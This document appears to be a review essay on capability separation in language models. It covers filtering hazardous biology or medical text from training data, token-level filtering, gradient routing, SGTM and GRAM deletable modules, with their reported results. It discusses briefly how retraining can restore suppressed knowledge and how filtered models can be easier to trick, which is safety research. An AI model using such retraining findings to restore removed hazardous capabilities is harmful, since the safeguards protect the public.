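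They assigned a group of hidden units to each class and used a loss that compares the activity in the correct group with the total:

$$L = \log(\text{total activity}) - \log(\text{activity in the correct group}).$$

The loss is about 0.22 if the correct group has 80% of the activity, and about 2.30 if the activity is spread evenly over ten groups. Bazhenov and colleagues compared three networks. The first kept all the connections between groups, so only the loss encouraged separation. The second used the same loss but had no connections between groups. The third was a dense network with the usual classification loss. The table gives each network's accuracy, followed in brackets by the number of pulse-driven operations per image in its hidden layers.

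| Version | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, dense | 98.18% (2.56 million) | 91.67% (6.02 million) | 82.82% (131,000) |
| Separating loss, dense | 98.15% (492,000) | 91.68% (311,000) | 83.27% (19,300) |
| Separating loss, connections cut | 98.15% (37,000) | 91.68% (36,000) | 82.74% (1,890) |

The separating loss had almost no effect on accuracy. With this loss in place, cutting the connections between groups left accuracy unchanged on two datasets, lowered it by half a point on the third, and reduced the number of operations roughly tenfold. In the dense version, many of the operations went to suppression, with groups keeping each other's activity mostly separate through strong negative weights. Deleting one group could therefore disturb the others, which is a good reason to cut the connections even when the loss has already separated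 the activity.

The test is easier than it looks, however. Human labels supplied the division into classes, so it didn't have to be learned, and each group only had to recognise one class. All the groups also shared the convolutional layers that extract features from the image. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, each group had five units per hidden layer, and cutting the connections removed only about 2,000 of 352,000 parameters. Almost everything the classes had in common stayed in the shared layers, where the separation couldn't interfere with it.

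## What is lost when a capability's training data is removed?

Sparse wiring, penalties and routers all constrain the network itself. If accuracy falls, it can be hard to tell whether two subjects help each other or whether the constraint itself hurt performance. Data filtering avoids this problem because it leaves the network unconstrained. For example, a developer can remove virology from the training data and train an ordinary dense network on everything else. If that network is worse at general biology than one also trained on virology, then the virology texts were helping with biology, regardless of how either network organizes what it has learned.

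A filtered network also gives modular designs a realistic target, and Roland and colleagues compare their modular models with one.

Filtering reveals much less about modules. A filtered network contains no virology to locate, and it can use every unit for the remaining subjects, while a network with a virology module has to fit virology as well. Filtering might therefore leave performance on biology intact even if separating the two subjects within one network would reduce it. Filtering virology tests whether a network needs the virology texts to learn biology, but not whether it could learn virology without biology, which the parity experiments suggest would be hard.

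### Filtering out hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter meant to keep material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The filter first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go into the training data. A small text classifier then checks the rest and restores those it labels harmless. A developer can also skip the classifier and discard everything the list flags. Every version of the filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

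O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters in two phases, first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more academic papers and worked questions. They tried both versions of the filter in both phases.

They tested for hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a completion version, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options.

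| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Hazardous biology, four choices | Hazardous biology, completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| List only | List only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| List only | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
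| List and classifier | List only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Random guessing would give a score of about 25% on the first three tests. The filtered models show almost no knowledge of hazardous biology on the completion test, but they keep about half of the unfiltered model's above-chance score on the four-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would explain part of the difference between the two tests. Extra practice on such questions raised both the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

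O'Brien and colleagues saw no degradation in unrelated abilities, and the average in the last column even rose for three of the four filtered models. But most of that rise came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the unfiltered model scored 47% and the filtered ones between 47% and 54%. It's hard to see why training on less virology would improve these scores. The extra practice on multiple-choice questions also raised them by 8 to 10 points, so they evidently change a lot for reasons unrelated to the filter. The average could therefore easily mask a small real loss. As with EMO, even a drop of one or two points could matter, and O'Brien and colleagues don't report a compute ratio. The safest conclusion is that any loss outside biology was too small for these tests to detect.

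### Absent or merely suppressed

A model that fails a test may still contain the knowledge being tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, cites an argument by Jain and colleagues that safety training often leaves existing capabilities in place and adds a "wrapper" that suppresses them. Further training can then bring them back quickly.

To check whether filtering had prevented learning or only hidden it, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on hazardous-biology text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times more than models that had learned the subject and then been trained to suppress it. Further training on encyclopedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology soon undid the suppression, but had no such effect on the filtered models. This is good evidence that filtering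 prevented the learning. The barrier is still modest in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, because somebody who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run many thousands.

The filtered models could still use hazardous biology information when given it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. So the removed documents had taught the model facts, but it had learned how to find answers in technical passages from other training data. Merullo and colleagues' edit similarly separated recalling facts from reading them in a text.

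Looking up facts may not fully replace knowing a subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and that the same could be true of language models. According to the review, nobody has directly tested this in large models on complex, realistic tasks.

### How much harmless text goes too

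A filter can remove harmless documents or miss unwanted ones. Precision is the share of removed documents that belong to the unwanted subject, and recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues report 44% precision and 98% recall for the list of terms, before the classifier restores any documents. The list caught 8.4% of the 410 million documents in the main training phase, or about 35 million. At 44% precision, 56% of these, or about 19 million, would be harmless.

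The true number is probably higher than 44%, which comes from a test set in which more than a third of the documents were hazardous and many of the rest were biology papers or web pages that the list had already caught. The published figures imply that the list flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in that set. The rate must be much lower on the web as a whole, where the list flagged only 8.4% of all documents. But hazardous documents are also much rarer on the web, which raises the share of false alarms among the documents removed.

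Another of O'Brien and colleagues' models allows a rough estimate of what share of the documents caught by the list are harmless. For this model, the classifier discarded a document only if it rated some part of it at least 50% likely to be hazardous, and the two stages together removed 0.94% of the documents in the main phase. If the classifier is right, about 89 of every 100 documents that the list catches are harmless, but the classifier makes mistakes too.

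In the table, the unfiltered model scored 44.9% on MMLU. The two models that used the classifier in the final phase scored 44.8% and 43.9%, and the two that used the list alone both scored 43.2%. Much of the small loss seems to have come from removing harmless science, although four models are too few to be sure, and some loss is expected on MMLU's few biology subjects.

Discarding tens of millions of harmless documents did little damage, because much of what they contained probably appears in other documents and O'Brien and colleagues had plenty of text left. They trained the filtered models on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, repeating a little of the remaining text to make up the difference. A developer who has already used all the good text available would lose more.

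### Removing words instead of documents

A document can also be only partly about an unwanted subject, so filtering whole documents removes too much or too little even when every label is correct. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping biology, as a stand-in for removing something dangerous.

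Labelling every token by hand would be impractical, so the procedure started from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another classified which descriptions were medical, leaving about 600 features. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were four or more standard deviations more active than usual on it. The procedure then added any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until there were no more tokens to add. Without this last step, it might label "catheter" as medical but miss "insert the" in front of it.

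Running a 9-billion-parameter model and its autoencoder over the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used the labels to train a classifier that needs much less. It is built on two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. The classifier needs both directions because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, depending on what comes before and after.

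They then filtered the medical tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

In the training set Rathi and Radford used, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, so a document filter would have to discard most of the set to catch every medical passage. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, and about half the tokens in those documents weren't medical.

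Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models on data from which each filter had removed 3% to 50% of the tokens. At the same loss on medical text, the token-filtered models were better at biology than the document-filtered ones. In the largest models, the compute ratio on medical text was about 1/7,000 with token removal and about 1/30 with document filtering.

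The largest token-filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One model's answer to a question about how adults usually get botulism listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The models' scores fell slightly on biology questions and didn't fall noticeably on other sciences or the humanities.

### Bad labels or real dependence

Filtering medical text out of the training data can make a model worse at biology for two reasons. The filter may also remove biology text by mistake, or the medical text may have helped the model learn biology. Better labels can reduce the first loss but not the second, so only the second is evidence that the two subjects are hard to separate.

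With perfect labels, an experimenter could separate these two effects by training one model without the medical text and another without the harmless text that the filter wrongly removed, then comparing each with an unfiltered model. Nobody has perfect labels, but some of Rathi and Radford's results come close to this comparison. Token and document filtering aim to remove the same subject, so when they damage medical ability equally but biology unequally, the difference is probably due to precision. Rathi and Radford also adjusted several classifiers so that each removed exactly 20% of the tokens. The more accurate classifiers reduced medical ability more for a given loss on other text. Since they all removed the same amount of text, the improvement must have come from better choices of which tokens to remove.

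The loss that remains after these improvements is an upper limit on the dependence, as long as the filter catches nearly everything. If it misses many medical documents, they may still help the model learn biology, and the subjects will look more independent than they are. Low precision makes them look more dependent. Missing either error rate is therefore a reason to distrust an estimate of how much filtering harms other subjects. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, for instance, the strict filter caused a far larger compute penalty on neighbouring subjects than the weaker one, though the subjects were related in the same way.

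The small biology loss also depends on where Rathi and Radford drew the line. They counted virology, immunology, human physiology and medical genetics as medicine, and left non-medical genetics and biochemistry to biology. They then removed medical documents and medical words from the biology text used to measure the loss. This is a reasonable way to test whether the filter removes what they intended, but someone who counts physiology as biology would say the model had lost a good deal of biology.

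Labels needn't be very detailed to be useful. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens. Random errors did more harm, and when Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective at suppressing medical capability. A developer can compensate by removing anything faintly suspicious, and larger models can learn more from what is left, but removing more text lowers performance on everything else.

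### Does a larger model fill the gap?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models recovered less of the medical knowledge that the filter removed. The compute ratio on medical text fell as models grew, under both kinds of filtering. If a network could work out medicine from biology, chemistry and general knowledge, one would expect larger models to recover more.

This doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less medicine than smaller ones. Suppose the unfiltered model's loss on medical text falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-\alpha}$, and the filtered model's loss falls more slowly, as $C^{-\beta}$. The unfiltered model can match the filtered one with an amount of compute proportional to $C^{\beta/\alpha}$, so the compute ratio is proportional to

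$$C^{\beta/\alpha - 1}.$$

If $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$, then when the filtered model's compute grows a hundredfold, the compute an unfiltered model needs to match it at medicine grows only tenfold. The ratio of the unfiltered model's compute to the filtered model's therefore falls tenfold. The filtered model keeps improving at medicine, but it falls further behind an unfiltered model with the same compute.

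The trend suggests that most of what a model needs to predict medical papers comes from medical text rather than text on related subjects. This is encouraging for separability, since it means that even subjects as close as medicine and biology can share fairly little that matters for performance on either. But medical papers are full of specific facts that other text wouldn't supply. Training on other subjects might help more on a test of clinical reasoning in unfamiliar cases, but these models were too small for such a test. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A much more capable model might learn a good deal from the few medical passages that the filter misses, or from examples in its prompt.

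### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, concludes that filtering training data is more effective for broad domains than for narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* makes a similar distinction and cites studies of both cases. Filtering worked for whole areas of science in O'Brien and colleagues' models and in smaller ones that Lee and colleagues trained. It worked less well for harmful tendencies, such as toxic language, and in one study for niche scientific topics.

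The evidence on tendencies includes *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which scored web text for harmfulness and tried both removing harmful passages and rewriting them with an explanation of the harm. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed and extended these experiments. They found that models trained on filtered text and then taught to behave safely were sometimes easier to trick than models that had seen the harmful text, and didn't consistently resist harmful retraining any better. Li and colleagues had similar results with toxic text. Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

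That can't be the whole explanation, since filtering did work for hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference is between knowledge and tendencies. A fact about how a particular virus mutates is precise and appears in few documents, so a model trained without those documents can't learn it. Being insulting takes no precise knowledge, because a model can put an insult together from ordinary words and an ordinary understanding of what upsets people. No filter could remove those without ruining the model, so the tendency depends almost entirely on capabilities that the developer wants to keep.

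Rathi and Radford's experiments on refusals fit this account. They taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with medical tokens removed learned this better than the unfiltered one, refusing about twice as many medical questions without refusing noticeably more of the others. Rathi and Radford think the filtered model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model can't recognise toxic text that way, because the words also appear in harmless sentences in its training data. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text, but were worse than the unfiltered model at the finer distinction between neurology and infectious disease.

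Another likely reason is that hazardous biology is easier to label than harmfulness. Hazardous biology has its own vocabulary, so a list of terms could catch 98% of the hazardous documents in the test set. Harmfulness depends much more on context, so the same sentence may be abuse in one place and a quotation in a news report in another.

The failure on niche topics is harder to explain this way, because a niche topic is knowledge too. One possibility is that a model can learn more about a narrow topic than a broad one from the text that remains. If a developer removes everything about one family of viruses, the rest of virology still describes what that family has in common with others, whereas removing all of virology leaves the model only cell biology and chemistry to work from. To keep a model ignorant of one family, a developer may therefore have to remove a good deal of virology with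 it, which leaves the model less text for learning general biology.

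## What does it cost to assign capabilities to modules during training?

A model trained without virology papers is little help to virologists. Serving them requires a second model trained on the full data, and every further combination of subjects requires another. Gradient routing needs only one training run. The network trains on all the data, but the developer controls which parameters each piece of text can update. If virology papers mostly update one small module, the developer can delete that module for most users and keep it for a few.

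### Blocking part of the gradient

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. The network computes its output and loss as usual. The program then works backwards from the loss to find each unit's gradient, and this is where it intervenes, by multiplying each step by a number $\alpha$ that depends on the training example:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

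The sum runs over every unit $u$ that receives the output of unit $v$. Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training. Suppose raising $v$ would raise the loss by 3 through one later unit and by 2 through another. The ordinary gradient for $v$ is then 5. If the first path has $\alpha = 0$ for virology text, the gradient for $v$ on a virology paper is 2.

In their first test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16, and added an L1 penalty on all 32. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The two groups of digits do have a lot in common, since a network trained on 0 to 4 alone could also encode 5 to 9 well enough to reconstruct them.

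Removing a module did serious harm to a language model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss on virology papers by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, evidently because the rest of the network had come to rely on them. The team then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and tried to reteach it virology from two examples. After that, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text. So the units held knowledge of virology that the rest of the network lacked, but an engineer couldn't remove them without having to repair the model.

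### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* describes an improved version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It reserves one attention head and 64 MLP units in every layer for the unwanted subject. What happens to a piece of text depends on its label:

| Label | Parts that process the text | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | Whole network | Reserved ones only |
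| Wanted subject | Everything except the reserved part | All the others |
| No label | Whole network | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The second rule prepares the network for this by regularly making it run without them during training.

SGTM also computes the full gradient before discarding the part that belongs to protected parameters, so the reserved parameters still get the right update. Cloud and colleagues instead stopped gradients at the activations of the masked units, which distorted the gradients of all earlier layers.

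This makes a large difference to how much performance the model loses. When both methods were used to remove biology from the same model, with reserved parts of the same size, the older method finished with losses that a model trained on filtered data had reached after about 20% of its training. SGTM came much closer to normal performance on general subjects. The subjects overlapped just as much in both cases, so the older method itself must have caused most of its drop in performance.

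### How unlabelled text finds the right module

Developers with labels good enough for routing could also use them to filter the data. Routing has an advantage when some labels are missing, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled text builds useful features in the module. These features also help to predict similar unlabelled text, which reduces the error that would otherwise train the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

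In a very small model of this, a prediction is the sum $r + m$, where $r$ comes from the shared part of the network and $m$ from the module, and the right answer is 1. Both start at zero, and each update is proportional to the remaining error, $1 - r - m$. A labelled example changes only $m$, while an unlabelled one changes both equally. If the labelled examples come first, $m$ reaches 1 and no error is left, so the unlabelled examples don't change $r$. If half the examples have labels and the two kinds alternate, $m$ gets about twice as many updates as $r$, and they end at about ⅔ and ⅓. If a filter discarded the labelled half and there were no module, the unlabelled half would bring $r$ to 1.

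Real networks can do better than this, because a unit's gradient also depends on how strongly later layers use its output. A reserved unit that already helps with a subject therefore tends to get larger updates from further text on that subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports some direct evidence of this. With all masking switched off in a trained network, text on the unwanted subject produced larger relative gradients in the reserved parameters than in the others. However, the other parameters got only slightly larger gradients from wanted text than from unwanted text, so gradient size can't be the whole explanation.

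Absorption can also include concepts that were not labeled. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". This would help a developer remove everything the model knows about the western United States, but not if they wanted to keep its knowledge of Oregon.

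### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

The first test of SGTM used a model with 64 million parameters and a large set of English children's stories with Spanish translations. Spanish was the unwanted subject, a convenient choice because the true labels are known, so the researchers could hide some of them and observe the effect.

When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabeled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as completely as a perfect filter. A filter that missed the same 1% left the model noticeably better at Spanish. SGTM did worse than filtering on English, ending with the loss that the filtered model had reached after about 80% of its training. It also did worse on English at most other error rates, including when the labels wrongly marked English stories as Spanish.

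The paper measures how much Spanish escapes into the rest of the network with a quantity called leakage:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}.$$

In one run, the model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved part was deleted, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English plus 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so the leakage was about 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

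Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. The reserved part had 64 units per layer in every model, so its share of each MLP block fell from an eighth to about 3%. These results are encouraging, but 64 million parameters is still tiny. The leakage figures may also be too low, because deleting part of a network can make it give Spanish words extremely small probabilities, which a simple adjustment to its outputs would reverse. The researchers made that adjustment in their other tests but not when they measured leakage.

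### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In a second, more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using an automatic classifier to label the articles. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives each method's compute penalty relative to an unfiltered model.

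| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | 10% gain |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | 15% gain |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% or 6% |

The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general subjects as 6% in some places and 5% in others, both small compared with the penalty for sparse weights. However, both filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general subjects, because they used the freed training time for more general text. Compared with the weak filter, SGTM's result is equivalent to using about 86% of the compute (0.95/1.10). These figures are also rough, since replacing 3.7% of the text gives a model only about 4% more text on everything else, which doesn't fully explain the weak filter's 10% gain.

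The penalty was much larger on neighbouring subjects, at 38% for SGTM compared with 7% for the weak filter, which used the same biology labels. Absorption makes up for missing labels, but it is also a likely reason for this larger penalty. Articles on medicine contain a good deal of biology, and if the reserved part absorbs it, deleting that part removes biology that medicine relies on along with the biology the developer wanted to remove. SGTM still kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, while removing more biology. A second experiment, with military and warfare as the unwanted subject, gave a similar pattern.

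The SGTM model relearned the deleted biology slowly. It needed 92 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model's performance, as did the strictly filtered model. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure needed 13 million.

The reserved part was not much use, though. Before deletion, the full model's penalty on biology was 85%, so it had learned biology about as well as an ordinary model does in 15% of its training. A developer could use this version of SGTM to remove biology knowledge, but not to offer it to selected users. When the researchers made the reserved part four times as wide and let biology articles update some of the shared weights, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%. Deletion then left more biology knowledge in the model, with a penalty of 88% instead of 99%.

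### Adding modules that have to work

Roland and colleagues needed modules that people could actually use. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds several small MLP blocks to each layer, one for each specialist subject. The original MLP block, the attention layers and everything else form a core that is always on. The output of the enlarged block is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

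where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no learned router. During training the label on the text determines which module runs, and after training the developer decides.

Three settings control how much the core and the modules share. The core and the virology module process each batch of virology text together. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$. If $p_{\text{as}}$ is 0.3, ten virology batches update the module ten times and the core about three times. On general text, the core always learns, and with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$ one randomly chosen module also runs and learns. The third setting determines how often specialist text appears in training.

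Roland and colleagues assigned four topics to modules in small models trained on children's stories, and varied the first probability. The table gives compute ratios, so a value of 1 means the model is as good as an unrestricted one.

| Core learns from specialist text | General stories | Topics switched on | Topics switched off | Switched off, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ($p_{\text{as}} = 0$) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
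| Always ($p_{\text{as}} = 1$) | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Complete isolation lowers performance on general stories by 7 points, because the core doesn't learn from the specialist stories. It lowers performance on the specialist topics by 16 points, probably because a small module can't learn them as well without help from the core. Full sharing avoids both drops, but switching a module off then has very little effect.

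The other probability, $p_{\text{cr}}$, also involves a tradeoff. If modules are never trained on general text ($p_{\text{cr}} = 0$), the core scores 0.98 on general stories by itself but only 0.87 with a module switched on, because the module has not learned to avoid interfering. If a module is present for every general batch, the core comes to depend on having one and scores 0.79 alone. When $p_{\text{cr}}$ is between about 0.4 and 0.8, the core scores around 0.93 with or without a module. Making the modules safe to switch on and off therefore lowers the core's score by about 0.05 from the best it achieves alone.

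### Children's stories, with 4 to 20 modules

For their main test on stories, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million parameters on 2 million stories covering 48 topics, setting $p_{\text{as}}$ to 0.3 and $p_{\text{cr}}$ to 0.5. They compared this model with five others trained separately, one on only the 44 general topics and the other four on those topics plus one specialist topic each.

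GRAM's compute ratio was 0.94 on general stories (0.96 for filtering), 0.95 on topics that were switched on (0.96 for filtering) and 0.77 on topics that were switched off (0.78 for filtering). The differences between GRAM and filtering are all within the margin of error. Even without knowledge of aliens, a model can predict much of an alien story from knowing how children's stories usually go. Given an opening about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his house, GRAM continued with a small glowing alien when its alien module was on and with tiny robots when it was off.

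Roland and colleagues then increased the number of modules from 4 to 20. The core stayed at about 0.88, and topics switched on stayed between 0.89 and 0.91. Topics switched off rose from about 0.65 to 0.74, so isolation became somewhat weaker. The specialist topics shared a fixed 20% of the training text, so each module got less as the number grew. The experiment shows that one core can support many modules, but all 20 held narrow topics from the same kind of story.

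### Four specialist subjects

The most realistic test used models with 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens of educational web text, computer code and scientific papers. The four specialist subjects, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module had 49 million parameters.

GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text and on subjects, whether they were switched on or off. It used as much compute as one ordinary training run, while filtering needed five runs to produce the same five combinations. With the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio on virology was about 0.98. As Roland and colleagues raised the multiplier on the module's output from 0 to 1, performance on virology improved smoothly and general performance hardly changed.

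Switching on all four modules at once did not reduce the model's performance on virology, even though the four were never all on together during training. One training run therefore gives 16 possible combinations, since each module can be on or off.

To get these results, Roland and colleagues had to show GRAM the specialist text three or four times as often as its share of the data. They later traced this to a detail of the training program. Large models usually add up gradients from several small batches before each update. In most of the GRAM runs, all the small batches behind an update contained the same kind of text. When the team instead mixed different kinds, and kept each module's gradients separate, the results in a model with 200 million parameters changed a lot:

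| Model | Batches behind each update | General text | Subjects switched on | Subjects switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | One kind of text | 0.95 | 0.76 | – |
| Unrestricted | Mixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| GRAM | One kind of text | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GRAM | Mixed | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |

Each of these results comes from a single run. With unmixed batches, GRAM seemed to lose a quarter of its training on the specialist subjects. The unrestricted model lost just as much, so the loss came from the programming choice to leave batches unmixed, not from keeping subjects apart. Anyone who had tested only GRAM with unmixed batches could easily have blamed modularity. With mixed batches, GRAM did better than the unrestricted model on the specialist subjects, perhaps because each subject had extra parameters to itself.

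### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, increasing the training text in proportion to the parameter count and keeping specialist text at 1% of the general data. In the comparison of models that kept only virology, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. General performance remained near that of the unrestricted model, while the compute ratio on the deleted subjects fell as the models grew. Larger models also recovered less of those subjects when retrained on a fixed amount of specialist text.

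The suggested explanation is that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text. Larger models learn more that is specific to virology, so they lose more without it. Rathi and Radford saw the same trend when they filtered medical text.

Here too, larger models are still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms even as the ratio falls, as Roland and colleagues point out in a plain-language summary of the work. A developer worried about what a model can help someone do should therefore measure its absolute ability, because a model with a low compute ratio could still be dangerously capable.

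The evidence is weakest for the two largest model sizes, which had only one run each. The model with 5 billion parameters was also the only GRAM model in the series that used mixed batches, and the team failed to reduce the extra specialist text to match. Its virology score was therefore too high, so the published chart includes a dotted line showing what the researchers think it should have been.

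### When half the labels are missing

In another experiment, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text. For unlabelled text, GRAM kept the core and all the modules on and updated them all. The filter treated unlabelled text as general, as it would have to in practice.

In models with 400 million parameters, the compute ratio on the deleted subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for the filter. On general text, GRAM scored slightly lower than the filter, at 0.96 against 0.99. Absorption would explain GRAM's lower ratio on the deleted subjects. The filter let half the virology papers into the ordinary training data, and the model learned virology from them. GRAM learned from the same papers but apparently stored much of what it learned in the virology module, which the team then deleted. Roland and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly.

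Absorption requires the module to be running when the model trains on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues showed this with DEMix, an older design that gives each kind of text its own MLP block and runs only that block. They tried to remove a small model's ability to write stories about forests. Unlabelled forest stories went to the general block, which learned from them, so deleting the forest block did nothing to remove the capability unless every forest story had a label. Their own method did better than filtering whenever labels were missing, but its loss on other stories rose with the amount of text they routed.

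The missing labels in these experiments were mostly chosen at random, which makes the task easier. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a virology discussion in slang or in another language. These documents may have less in common with the labelled papers, so a module trained on the papers might not absorb them. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as a question for future research.

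### Adapters and other alternatives

A simpler approach is to train the core on general text, freeze it, and add each specialist subject afterwards. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this with few extra parameters. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

In the models with 800 million parameters, a typical MLP matrix is 1,600 by 6,400, or about 10.2 million weights. The adapter passes its input through 128 numbers, so it has only 128 × (1,600 + 6,400) weights, or about 1 million. Deleting the adapter restores the original core exactly.

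On the four specialist subjects, LoRA did about as well as GRAM for the same compute, and about as well as filtering up to 5 billion parameters. On the children's stories, LoRA's core was worse (0.84 against 0.94). LoRA also got worse at every subject when all four adapters were on at once. With half the labels missing, it did no better than filtering, because the core had already learned from the unlabelled virology text. Roland and colleagues note that their setting favours LoRA, since each adapter had little text to learn from.

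The results barely changed when GRAM used adapters instead of MLP blocks, or when the LoRA procedure used MLP blocks instead of adapters. They depended on when and how each part learned rather than on the type of module.

DEMix did far worse on the stories, scoring 0.25 on general topics and 0.18 on specialist topics that were switched on. Roland and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared core, which means each block has to learn basic language separately. This explanation makes sense for the specialist blocks, which saw few stories, but is less convincing for the general block, which saw most of them. The result therefore probably overstates how much removing a shared core hurts performance.

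*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), which appeared at about the same time as GRAM, describes a method called NULLs. According to Roland and colleagues, NULLs uses sparse masks to store individual facts in parameters that a developer can later delete. It handles many facts at one model size, while GRAM handles a few broad subjects at many sizes. GRAM also limits how much the shared parameters learn from the unwanted text, which may isolate that knowledge better. Roland and colleagues report no direct comparison, so it's unclear which method costs less.

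### Small modules on a large core

GRAM reduced core performance only slightly on real data, partly because the specialist subjects together made up just 1% of the general data. Discarding all of that text would remove only about 1% of the training, so a core score close to 1 mostly shows that the modules didn't interfere with the core. It is little evidence of how much general knowledge depends on virology.

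The core score is also an average over all general text. If deleting virology made the model much worse at immunology, the average would hardly change. *Beyond Data Filtering* measured neighbouring subjects separately and found the large penalty there. Roland and colleagues didn't measure these subjects separately, so their results can't rule out a similar penalty. They also measured only loss, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

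The modules seem to contain fairly specific knowledge. Roland and colleagues looked at a few sentences word by word and found that switching off a module mainly affected technical terms such as "latency" and "fission", and barely affected grammar and everyday words. The core evidently supplied the English and probably most of the general science.

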